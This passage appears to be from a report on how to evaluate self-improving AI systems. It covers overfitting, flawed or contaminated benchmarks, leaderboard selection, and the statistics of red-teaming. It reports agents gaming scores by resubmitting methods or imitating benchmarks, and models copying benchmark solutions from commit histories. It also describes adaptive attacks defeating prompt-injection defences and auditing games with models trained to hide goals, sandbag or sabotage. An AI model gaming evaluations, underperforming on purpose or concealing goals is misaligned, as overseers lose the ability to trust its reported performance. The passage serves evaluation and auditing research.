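Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ECG-RSI*, tracked external scores over three rounds of a loop that trained a model to interpret electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity. They kept three sets of data separate from the training data: a feedback set of 3,000 questions for finding what the model got wrong, a selection set for choosing which of three new versions to keep, and seven outside benchmarks for measuring the result. No patient in the training data appeared in the development or evaluation data.

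In each round, the loop produced three batches of 10,000 questions aimed at the model's errors, partly by altering real ECGs and measuring the result. It trained one version of the model on each batch plus the data it had already accepted, and kept the best. Readers can use the published counts and scores to compare progress on all three sets.

| Round | Fall in error rate on feedback questions (points) | Gain on the selection set (points) | Average gain on seven outside benchmarks (points) |
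|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.9 | Not reported | 13.07 |
| 2 | 6.0 | 2.42 | 3.01 |
| 3 | 5.4 | 0.95 | 0.38 |

Errors on the feedback questions fell from 39.6% to 21.3% over the whole run, and they fell almost as quickly in the last round as in the first. But progress on the outside benchmarks nearly stopped in the last round. Four of the seven scores fell, one by only 0.15 points. The average gain of 0.38 points is also small compared with the variation between repeated results, which had a standard deviation of 1.4 points after the first round.

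Results on the selection set were a better warning than results on the feedback set, because gains on the selection set also slowed. The loop designed new training data around errors on the feedback set, so improvement on the feedback questions was the least surprising result. The selection set influenced only the choice between three versions.

This slowdown may have causes other than overfitting. A model new to ECGs may learn the basics in one round, leaving less for later rounds to add. Some of the gain would also have come without targeted data. In the second round, 10,000 ordinary questions added 0.93 points, compared with 3.01 for the targeted ones. To tell these explanations apart, Wang and colleagues could test the model on new questions from the same source as the feedback set. If its error rate there were also about 21%, the model would have learned that kind of question, and the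 outside benchmarks would require other skills. A much higher error rate would indicate that the loop had overfitted to the 3,000 questions in the feedback set.

*RRSI* (2026) gives clearer evidence of overfitting. It studies loops that rewrite agent harnesses while reusing the same limited set of tasks. Its method, regularised recursive self-improvement, restricts both what the agent proposes and which proposals the loop keeps. Chen, Zhu and Zheng report that the version without these restrictions scored 92.8 on its development tasks, the highest of any version, but averaged only 40.3 on tasks from outside the development distribution. That was within a point of the harness's score before any rewriting.

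The version with the highest development score was hardly better than the original harness on the outside tasks, which is the sign of overfitting. The gap between 92.8 and 40.3 matters less, since the outside tasks may simply be harder. The restricted loop did better on held-out tasks and other benchmarks, and its harnesses cost less to run. A rising cost per task is another warning sign, because extra instructions and steps can help on a few development tasks while adding expense on all the others.

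### Safety training beyond its own benchmarks

In AIDE² and the harness loops, the development tasks covered the skill the developers wanted. Safe behavior is harder to cover, because a model can learn to avoid one benchmark's version of deception and still deceive people in other ways. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) studied this problem at Anthropic in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 devised training methods for small open models. Each method targeted one of ten faults, including deception, flattery and compliance with disguised harmful requests.

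For each fault, the agents tried to improve scores on three to five benchmarks without seeing the test questions. The researchers measured the share of the gap to a perfect score that a method closed on each benchmark, then took the geometric mean of these shares as the development score. A method that closes 90% of the gap on one benchmark and 10% on another scores 30%, while one that closes 50% on both scores 50%. This favours methods that work across different tests. The researchers also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

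The researchers kept one further benchmark for each fault hidden, and the agents' instructions never mentioned it. The method with the best development score beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark for all ten faults. The researchers then used the hidden benchmarks to choose among the leading methods. Because this made the benchmarks part of the selection data, they ran the final test of the chosen methods with Petri, a tool that puts a model through simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. The trained models did better than the untrained ones for almost every fault and conversation length.

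The gains also persisted when the researchers applied the chosen methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. Each larger model had to be trained separately, so this tests the training method rather than the finished model.

Varied development data appears to have been important, since the results did not generalise when the agents optimised a single benchmark. An untrained model is still a weak baseline, because many kinds of safety training might beat it. A comparison with established methods on the hidden benchmarks, at equal training cost, would show how much the automated search added.

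The hidden benchmarks also protect against some kinds of cheating. The researchers excluded 2.4% of 1,601 agent runs based on monitoring. Some agents had resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance, and others had built training data to imitate a benchmark. Neither trick should help much on a benchmark hidden from the agents.

### Telling a narrow gain from overfitting

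A developer who has tested on both fresh samples and new tasks can use the pattern of gains to narrow down what caused them. Each gain in the table is the final version's score minus the original version's score on the same tasks.

| Fresh samples from the same source | New tasks or a new domain | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Close to the development gain | Clearly above zero | A real gain that transfers at least in part |
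| Close to the development gain | Zero or negative | A real gain that is limited to the original source |
| Much smaller than the development gain | Clearly above zero | A real gain, with luck or overfitting in the development score |
| Zero or negative | Zero or negative | Overfitting, or luck alone |

These readings assume that there are enough tasks to distinguish a small gain from none and that the graders don't share the development judge's bias. A gain limited to the original source can still be valuable. A company that only wants to fix bugs in its own software may not need an agent that can repair anyone else's, as long as it doesn't claim a more general improvement.

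Tests on material created after the system was frozen can also help reveal memorisation. AIDE², the Mendel Gödel Machine and ECG-RSI all relied on existing benchmarks, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that public test material may overlap with a model's training data. When only the harness changes, memorised answers tend to help the old and new versions alike, so they inflate the scores more than the gain. The gain is more likely to be inflated when the loop retrains the model, because the new training data may contain test material. If the gain holds on old tasks but disappears on later ones, the developer should check for memorisation, though the tasks themselves may also have changed.

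Chen, Zhu and Zheng found that 24 of 114 studies reported development gains that transferred only partly or not at all. In seven of those 24, external gains reversed in later rounds or failed to recur in another run. A system called DataFoundry, for example, did best after two rounds, and its score on financial tasks fell from 66.1 to 58.3 after a third. Such reversals are easy to miss because only 10 of the 90 studies that called their systems recursively self-improving reported development and audit scores for the same rounds.

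To find out when progress on the outside tasks stopped, a developer can save every promoted version and run them all on those tasks after the loop ends. Waiting until then keeps the results from influencing the loop, but they no longer count as an audit if the developer uses them to choose which version to release.

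## What makes a benchmark independent, and how does it stop being so?

The developers of AIDE² and the Mendel Gödel Machine tested their agents on benchmarks that other people had built. A benchmark is a shared set of tasks with a common way of scoring them. Suppose the developer of the bug-fixing agent reports 66% on its own held-out bugs and a rival reports 70% on a different set that it collected itself. The rival's bugs may be easier, so the scores don't show which agent is better. If both agents attempt the same benchmark, customers can compare them with each other and with every other system tested on it. Because someone else wrote the grader, a developer who misunderstands what counts as a fix also can't build that mistake into the test.

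A benchmark compares models fairly only if they are tested under the same conditions. The Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, therefore uses the same setup for every model it tests on a popular coding benchmark, as its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* explains. But even a benchmark with outside maintainers can have faulty graders. It can also lose its independence when developers train on its tasks, choose the test conditions, publish only their best entries or own the questions.

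### Bugs that a model could fix from memory

SWE-bench, released in 2023, uses real bug reports from 12 open-source Python projects. An agent sees the report and the code, and the grader runs hidden tests that came with the project's own fix. Some of these tests rejected correct fixes. In 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of the tasks, with three reviewers for each, and kept 500. Developers soon used this set, SWE-bench Verified, as a standard measure of coding ability.

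OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked the faults they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks.

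In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that a correct fix didn't need. One set of tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the bug report never mentioned, so a fix that used any other name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for work that wasn't part of the bug report. One report described a single fault in a mathematics library, but the tests came from an update that had fixed three.

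The audit found faults in 59.4% of the tasks it covered, but it covered only tasks that o3 had difficulty solving, so that rate does not apply to the whole benchmark. The 82 faulty tasks make up 16.4% of the benchmark's 500. If those 82 were unsolvable and the rest were sound, the highest possible score would be 83.6%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, up six points in six months.

Yet some models did solve tasks that should have been almost impossible. GPT-5.2 solved 31 of them. The tests for one required a new setting called `edit_only`, and in its written reasoning the model recalled that Django, the project in question, had added the setting around version 4.1. Those 31 tasks are worth 6.2 points, about as much as the best score rose in six months, although OpenAI doesn't show that memory caused the rise.

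Contamination is the presence of test material in a model's training data. OpenAI looked for it by giving GPT-5 the answers and having it question three other models for up to 15 turns per task. All three reproduced parts of the benchmark. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash repeated details of a task and its fix when given only the task's ID number. This proves that the models had seen some of the tasks, but it doesn't measure how much this raised their scores.

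Contamination can also create a false gain when a loop changes only the harness. Suppose the loop adds an instruction telling the bug-fixing agent to recall how the project fixed each bug. The score will rise on old, well-known bugs, but the instruction won't help with a customer's new ones.

Agents can also find answers during the test. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, dropped the newer benchmark SWE-bench Pro because some models had copied solutions from the projects' commit histories, the records of past code changes. A loop that promotes the highest-scoring harness would keep one that searched those histories.

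### The replacement was faulty too

In February 2026 OpenAI recommended replacing SWE-bench Verified with SWE-bench Pro, which has 731 public tasks in four programming languages. OpenAI withdrew the recommendation in July after an audit, which it described in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*.

An automated filter flagged 286 suspect tasks. AI agents investigated them, and a researcher made the final decision on each, classing 200 as broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Engineers separately reviewed the same tasks, five per task, and classed 249 as broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken. Neither review covered the other 445 tasks, so the true share may be higher.

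Some of the broken tasks had tests that checked so little of the requested feature that an incomplete fix could pass. Engineers judged this to be the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agent review.

The best pass rate on SWE-bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A score of 80.3% means about 587 of the 731 tasks passed. If 200 tasks are broken, only 531 are sound, so at least 56 of the passes came from broken tasks. By the engineers' count of broken tasks, at least 105 did. Lax tests can explain some of these passes, and lucky guesses or memory may explain others.

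Impossible tasks make a real improvement look smaller. If 16% of tasks are impossible, a true gain of 10 points on the others appears as 8.4 points overall. Lax tests are more dangerous in an improvement loop, because the agent may learn to do just enough to pass, and its score can then rise without any real improvement.

OpenAI had a stake in both audits, because the benchmarks rank its models against competitors'. The February audit looked only at tasks that o3 had trouble solving, so it could find tests that had unfairly lowered OpenAI's scores but was unlikely to find tests that had unfairly raised them. The July audit did look for lax tests. OpenAI also published evidence of contamination in its own model and withdrew its recommendation, neither of which was flattering.

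Another audit, the forum post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, gives some support. It covers all of SWE-bench Pro and reports that 15% to 24% of the tasks are unsolvable. If we leave out the tasks with lax tests, OpenAI's two counts come to about 23% and 25%, near the top of that range. The audit isn't peer-reviewed, and its author says the benchmark's maintainers didn't reply.

### Wrong answers in the answer key

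A benchmark can contain many errors even when each problem has a single correct answer, which should make it easier to grade than code. FrontierMath, built by the research organisation Epoch AI, consists of difficult unpublished problems written by mathematicians, and a program checks each answer. In May 2026, Epoch AI reported in a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The version released in June, described in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350.

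Scores on the old and new versions aren't comparable. Suppose a model solved 20 of the 50 problems in Tier 4, the hardest part, and failed the seven that Epoch later removed. Its score would rise from 40% to 46.5% even though it solved no new problems, and corrected answers may raise it further. To measure progress, testers have to run the older models on the new version too.

Models can help find such errors. EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) reports a December study of MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test. Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder gave 5,406 questions to 12 models and looked for cases where the models agreed on an answer that differed from the key. The key was wrong in 63 of 69 such cases, and the models' shared answer was right in 61. Finding suspect questions this way takes little effort,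 but it misses errors where the models disagree or have learned the key's wrong answer. People also have to settle each dispute, because models can share mistakes.

### Two scores on the same day

ARC-AGI-3 tests whether an AI system can work out the rules of unfamiliar games without instructions, in about as few actions as a person. When OpenAI launched its GPT-6 Astra model in September 2026, its announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gave a score of 99.9%. On the same day, ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, published both that figure and a score of 62.7% in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, along with results for other amounts of reasoning.

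| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Difference (points) | Cost, Standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 | $38,000 | $21,000 |
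| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 | $50,000 | $23,000 |

With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it selects. The Provider Adapter also uses features that OpenAI designed to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense long conversations.

OpenAI had argued for these features in July in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. With both settings changed, the score of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, rose from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games. OpenAI argues that it trains and sells its models with these features, so a test without them underrates the product. ARC Prize replies that a minimal shared interface is the fairest way to compare companies, and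 that a truly general AI should be able to cope with it.

The right figure depends on the claim. A claim that Astra is better than Sol should compare Astra's 62.7% with Sol's 7.8%, both on the private games with the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* corrects the outlet's launch coverage, which had compared 99.9% with 7.8%. The 99.9% is evidence of what Astra can do with OpenAI's memory features. Measuring what those features add also requires keeping the reasoning effort the same, and Astra's two headline scores used different effort levels. The features add 45 points at high effort and 36 at maximum effort.

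Neither score shows that Astra is an artificial general intelligence (AGI), which ARC Prize defines as a system that can learn any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person. ARC Prize says it does not claim this, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world.

A developer checking an improvement loop has to decide which parts of the setup to hold fixed. If the loop retrains the model, both versions should use the same harness. If the loop rewrites the harness, the developer should fix the model, reasoning effort and budget, and let only the harness differ. A benchmark that requires its own harness would hide the improvement in this second case. TNW reports that a harness built by Nvidia took Claude Opus 5 from 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3 to clearing every level, so a large gain can come entirely from the harness.

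Benchmark operators change harnesses too. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, Epoch made major upgrades to its harness for that benchmark in February 2026, and it runs only the 484 tasks that work reliably on its computers. A model that Epoch tested in March may therefore score higher than one it tested in January partly because of the upgrades.

### Private entries on a public leaderboard

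Developers who can test many versions, or one version under many conditions, can also choose which score to publish. The best-documented dispute concerns Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, where visitors enter a prompt and vote for the better of two anonymous answers. Arena turns the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, which estimates each system's strength from its wins and losses. On Arena's scale:

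chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((B's score − A's score) / 400))

A lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of votes, and a lead of 11 points about 52%.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) found that Meta had privately tested 27 versions before it released its Llama 4 models. Developers could test several versions anonymously and publish only the best score. Singh and colleagues argue that this inflates the published score, because the best of many noisy results is usually a lucky one.

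*The Leaderboard Illusion* and Arena's operator, LMArena, disagree about how much a developer gains from testing multiple versions of a model. The paper reports simulated gains of about 100 points from ten versions in one passage and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that these numbers depend on an arbitrary assumption about how widely the versions vary. LMArena estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and expects it to disappear as new votes come in.

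Singh and colleagues also submitted the same model twice under different names. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them on the leaderboard. LMArena replied, correctly, that the margins of error overlap, but choosing the best of several scores takes advantage of such chance differences. If the margins of about 21 points are 95% intervals, each score has a standard deviation of about 11 points. The best of 27 identical models would then score about 21 points too high on average. That inflation is far below the paper's simulated figures, and more votes would reduce it further.

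Fresh votes can remove the effect of luck, but they don't stop a developer from using Arena to guide development. If 27 versions really differ, the one that voters like best may have an attractive style and be no better at coding or mathematics. LMArena considers it a benefit that the tests help developers find their best models. That is a reasonable service, but the winning score is then weak evidence of improvement in anything except appeal to voters.

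A leaderboard can also rank a different version of a model from the one the public gets. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) quotes a statement from Arena that the version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick on its leaderboard had been customised to appeal to human voters. Arena added the public version separately and said that Meta should have made the customisation clearer.

Access to Arena's data may also matter. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all Arena data. When they trained a model on a mixture with 70% Arena data, its win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefits on other tasks. LMArena points out that ArenaHard uses 500 fixed prompts and a model judge, so this doesn't prove that the model would gain as much with human voters.

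Both sides have a stake in this. Many of the researchers work for Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard, and Arena depends on the cooperation of the companies it ranks.

Arena has since changed some of its rules. Under its April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, Arena marks a model's score from pre-release testing as preliminary until enough people have voted on the public version. For models that first appear on Arena, the developer must confirm in writing that the tested and released versions are identical. Arena also lists the models it has retired. Singh and colleagues had found that it quietly stopped showing 205 of 243 models to voters while officially listing only 47 as retired. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records changes to the scoring methods, with entries as recent as October 2026.

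Developers can still test several versions in private, see the results and withdraw the ones they don't want. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every score and to limit the number of private versions, for example to three at a time. Willison criticised Arena's first response for ignoring the unpublished scores, from which the public could also learn how often a company's attempts fail. Readers can't estimate how much luck contributed to the winning score unless they know at least the number of attempts.

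### When a developer owns the questions

OpenAI paid for much of FrontierMath, but many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems didn't know this. Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to reveal the company's involvement, and received it only shortly before OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024. The following month, Epoch's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* disclosed that OpenAI owned the 300 problems it had commissioned and had the solutions to all but 50, for which it would receive only the questions.

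Epoch was still finishing that set in January 2025, so it couldn't yet have used the set to check the FrontierMath score that OpenAI had announced for o3. Epoch said in the forum discussion *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. These disclosures contain no evidence that OpenAI broke the agreement.

But even a developer that keeps such a promise could use the scores to choose between versions of a model, or study the failures and collect similar training material. In either case, the developer would be using FrontierMath to guide the model's development.

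The 50 problems allow a partial check. If a model does much better on the 250 problems whose solutions its developer holds than on the other 50, the developer may have used that access. The two sets may also differ in difficulty, so Epoch would need to compare the gap with the gaps for other companies' models. If a model would be expected to solve about 25% of each set, chance alone could easily produce a gap of up to 13 points.

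OpenAI later paid for harder problems too. According to Epoch's page for the June 2026 version, OpenAI still has exclusive access to a subset of the problems. This gives OpenAI information that its competitors lack, but it doesn't control the grading, because Epoch may test any company's models on the commissioned problems and publish the scores.

### What each defence costs

Moritz Hardt, who co-created the Ladder and has written a book on benchmarks, considers them fundamentally broken but fixable, according to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026). The available fixes all cost money or give up something else that testers want.

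Private tasks reduce contamination, but experts have to write them from scratch, and outsiders have a harder time checking them. A forum user could audit SWE-bench Pro because its tasks were public. FrontierMath's problems are mostly private, and their errors went uncorrected until Epoch reviewed the set about 19 months after announcing the benchmark. Epoch publishes 12 sample problems, which help readers understand the test but can't reveal errors in the rest. Private tasks also aren't fully secret when a model runs on its developer's servers, because the developer receives the questions.

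A model can't have memorised the answers to tasks written after its training, but someone has to keep collecting and checking new tasks. This month's tasks may also be harder than last month's, so old and new systems have to attempt the same batch to be compared fairly. That becomes impossible when a company withdraws an old model. The developer of the bug-fixing agent can avoid losing the old system by saving the original harness and using a model whose weights it can keep.

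Publishing the harness lets others reproduce a score and see what the system was allowed to do. Epoch publishes its prompt and code for FrontierMath, and ARC Prize now reports results from both harnesses with clear labels. But testing under several conditions is expensive. The 12 Astra runs in the table cost about $360,000 in total. A fixed public harness can also become outdated, and developers can tune their models to it.

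Grader audits need a lot of skilled labour. OpenAI's first review of SWE-bench involved about 5,100 task reviews and still left many faults. The human part of the SWE-bench Pro audit required another 1,430 reviews. AI agents can reduce the work, but in that audit they found fewer broken tasks than the engineers. Auditors should also examine tasks that models pass, since an audit of only the tasks they fail will miss most lax tests.

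*Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) proposes that every leaderboard should have a public audit trail, including audit results, the hidden requirements of the tests, checks for leaks and a second score on any cleaner subset of tasks. The second score is especially useful for improvement loops. If a gain of eight points on the full benchmark falls to one point on the cleaner subset, most of the gain probably came from faults in the benchmark.

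Maintainers also need rules for retiring a benchmark. They could stop using it for top models when scores approach the share of its tasks that are sound, or when models can reproduce its answers. Retirement breaks the historical record, so testers need to run the old and new benchmarks together for a while, at extra cost. Maintainers should set the rules in advance, because a developer who can declare a test invalid at any time may be tempted to do so when a competitor takes the lead.

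## What does a red team add, and what does it mean if it finds nothing?

A benchmark estimates how well a system does on average, while a red team searches for its worst behaviour. Suppose the bug-fixing agent deletes a customer's files whenever a bug report contains a certain kind of instruction, and one in 10,000 ordinary reports contains one. A benchmark of 700 bugs would probably include no such report, and even if it did, one failure would hardly change the average. But anyone who discovers the trigger can put it in every report they send.

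One confirmed failure therefore disproves the claim that the agent never deletes files, whatever its benchmark score, although it doesn't show how often ordinary customers would lose files. To confirm a failure, the team should reproduce it on the same version and have a person check the outcome, because automated graders make mistakes. Finding no failures is much weaker evidence, since the agent may still fail in situations that nobody tested.

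### What 300 clean attempts can show

Suppose testers give the agent 300 randomly chosen customer requests and see no failure. If the agent fails on a share *p* of such requests, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* independent attempts is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest failure rate still compatible with a clean result, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

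The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. With 300 attempts, the limit is 3/300, or 1%. An agent that fails on 1% of requests would handle all 300 without a failure about one time in 20.

This limit is an upper bound, and the true rate may be zero. Drug regulators use the same rule for side effects that never appeared in a trial, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that it can overstate how common an unseen side effect is. Still, a limit of 1% allows up to 100 failures in 10,000 requests. Lowering the limit to one in 10,000 would take 30,000 attempts without a failure. The rule also applies to subgroups, so if only 30 of the 300 requests involved databases, the limit for database requests is about 10%.

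*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends asking two questions about any report of zero harm: how thorough were the methods for detecting harm, and how many patients did the researchers study, and for how long? The first question matters just as much when testing the agent. If the testers recognise only half of the failures that occur during testing, the limit doubles to 2%.

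### Why a searching opponent breaks the rule

The 3/*n* rule assumes that every attempt has the same chance of exposing a failure and that the attempts are independent, but a red team's attempts meet neither condition. If its 300 attempts are 30 variations on each of ten ideas, and the variations succeed or fail together, the team has effectively made ten attempts, and the limit on the failure rate is 26%. The team also picks attempts that are more likely to cause failures, so its results don't measure the failure rate in ordinary use.

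A red team also learns as it goes. It might need 300 attempts to work out how the agent reads bug reports, then succeed in one in five attempts after that. Applying the rule after attempt 300 would have put the agent's failure rate below 1%.

Software testers have the same problem with fuzzing, in which a program feeds huge numbers of generated inputs to other software to make it fail. Greybox fuzzers keep the inputs that reach new parts of the code and build on them, so the chance of finding a given fault rises during the search. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) calls the resulting error in the risk estimate "adaptive bias". An engineer who ignores it may stop when the estimated risk looks acceptable, although reaching that level could take a search orders of magnitude longer.

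*Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* proposes using the chance that the next input reaches new code as an upper limit on the remaining risk. A red team could borrow the idea informally. If its last day of work still turned up behaviour nobody had seen before, it probably stopped too early. But a language model's behaviour has no agreed equivalent of code coverage, so this check gives a reason to continue and no numerical guarantee.

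### What a clean report has to state

*On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) reviews 228 red-teaming exercises and methods. The exercises lasted from thirty minutes to two weeks. Some asked for no particular expertise, while others used licensed professionals or security specialists, and some instructions never defined what counted as harmful. "The red team found nothing" could describe half an hour of testing by non-experts or two weeks by specialists, so a report of a clean result should include at least the following details.

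| Detail | Why a clean result depends on it | Example for the bug-fixing agent |
|---|---|---|
| Skill | Amateurs miss attacks that specialists know | Three security engineers, two of whom have attacked AI agents before |
| Time | Some failures appear only after the team understands the system | 80 hours each over two weeks |
| Access | A team that can read the defences can look for gaps in them | The harness code and full logs of the agent's actions |
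| Budget | Costs limit how many ideas the team can try | 20,000 runs of the agent |
| Scope | The result covers only the failures the team looked for | Deleting files, weakening tests and leaking passwords, but not attacks on the servers |
| Stopping rule | A team that can stop when it likes may stop before the hard part | The full 240 hours, however many failures the team finds |

In ordinary computer security, the two sides settle many of these points beforehand in rules of engagement. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) points out that such rules influence the results by favouring certain risks, methods and tools. Pay also affects the results, since a team that earns the same fee for a thin report has little reason to search hard. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) therefore recommends rewarding thorough discovery over minimal compliance.

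### Old attacks and adaptive opponents

Many developers test defences with a fixed set of attacks that worked on earlier systems. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences for language models with attacks adapted to each one. These attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. One defence let through 2% of a fixed set of attacks but 96% of the adapted ones.

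A low success rate against old attacks may mean only that the defence's designers prepared for those attacks. Some of the 12 defences came from training on known attacks, and their protection didn't extend to new ones. An improvement loop would probably have the same problem, because it would promote a harness that scores well on a fixed attack set whether the harness had removed the weakness or only learned to recognise the examples.

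The 90% figure doesn't predict how often real attackers would succeed. Nasr and colleagues allowed themselves plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, not how much computing that would take. They also note that filters which fail against determined attackers can still stop unsophisticated ones.

Human attackers were still useful alongside automated attacks. On a selected subset of the defences and scenarios, an automated search succeeded in 69% of cases, while human participants succeeded in all of them. The human figure pools results from a competition with more than 500 entrants, so it doesn't show that a typical person beats the software.

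Fixed attacks are still useful as regression tests. They take little effort to run, and running the same ones on two harnesses shows whether an old fault has come back. Comparing harnesses with adaptive attacks takes more care, because a team that attacks the old harness first will bring that experience to the new one. The developer can split the team, have each half start with a different harness, and compare how much effort each harness took to break.

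### Testing the red team with planted flaws

If a red team finds nothing, the developer needs to know how often it would have found a flaw that was there. The most direct way to measure this is to plant flaws. For the bug-fixing agent, a colleague could build ten harnesses with known faults, such as weakening a test when a bug is hard to fix, mix them with ten sound ones and give all 20 to the red team unlabelled. The share of faulty harnesses the team catches is its detection rate, and the share of sound ones it flags is its false alarm rate.

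AI researchers call such an exercise an auditing game. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes one that Anthropic gave to human research teams, who had to uncover the hidden goal of a model trained to keep it secret. People can play each game only once, because afterwards they know the answer, and there are too few experts for reliable statistics. Anthropic therefore gave the same game to AI agents, which can start afresh each time. It also tested a red-teaming agent on ten other planted behaviours.

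Other researchers have planted different flaws. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 behaviours in 56 models, including flattery and secret political loyalties, and trained the models not to confess. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) concealed which two of their five models deliberately underperformed on tests; the other three were harmless but had odd habits. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude to sabotage Anthropic's work without concealing it, and added two harmless versions.

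| Study | Who searched | Planted flaws found |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, hidden goal | One AI agent | 13% of runs |
| Anthropic, hidden goal | Many agents with pooled findings | 42% of runs |
| Anthropic, ten behaviours | Red-teaming agent, with people reviewing its transcripts | 7 of 10 |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | AI agent using ordinary chat | 35.5% of runs |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | The same agent with the most effective extra tool | 58.0% of runs |
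| Taylor and colleagues | Human team, 160 person-hours | 1 of 2 |
| Treutlein and colleagues | AI agent alone | 1 of 3 |
| Treutlein and colleagues | AI agent and a person | 3 of 3 |

A single detection rate can be misleading because some flaws are much easier to find than others. In AuditBench, the agent using ordinary chat identified a planted concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but a planted tendency to defer to users in only 17. When the agent had summaries of conversations from Petri, the automated tester that Anthropic used in its safety-training experiment, it identified the concern for animal welfare in 37 runs and the deference in 41. The agent also found planted behaviours more easily when the model had learned them from written descriptions rather than from examples.

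Harmless models are just as important in these tests. In Taylor and colleagues' game, the team flagged all three harmless models and one of the two that were underperforming, but cleared the other. After another 80 hours, and with permission to train the models, the team found the underperforming model it had missed but still classified three of the five wrongly. The game involved one team and opponents who were trying to fool it, so it gives no general detection rate.

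Treutlein and colleagues' agent failed in a different way. It produced about 2,100 transcripts, and its notes on individual transcripts almost always identified the sabotage. But it lost the evidence for two of the saboteurs when it summarised and averaged everything. The human auditor caught both by reading the transcripts with the most worrying scores, and classified all five models correctly within two hours. A red team's summary can therefore look clean even when its own notes record failures.

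Tests with planted flaws can also mislead. Anthropic tested its hidden-goal agent on the same game it had used to develop it, so the agent may do worse on other hidden goals. Attempts to plant a behaviour may also fail. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 AuditBench models before using them, and only seven clearly showed the behaviour they were supposed to have. Without such a check, a developer might blame the red team for missing a flaw that isn't there. Real flaws may be subtler than any that researchers think to plant.

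With these reservations, the detection rate gives a rough value to a clean result. Let *q* be the probability of a serious flaw before the search and *d* the detection rate. If the team never raises false alarms, then:

probability of a flaw after a clean result = *q*(1 − *d*) / (*q*(1 − *d*) + 1 − *q*)

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 30% chance of a serious flaw. If a red team that catches 70% of such flaws finds nothing, that chance falls to about 11%, but if the team catches only 35%, it falls to about 22%. The detection rate is also uncertain, since a team that finds seven out of ten planted flaws could have a true rate anywhere from about 35% to 93%.

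### When the output is a research paper

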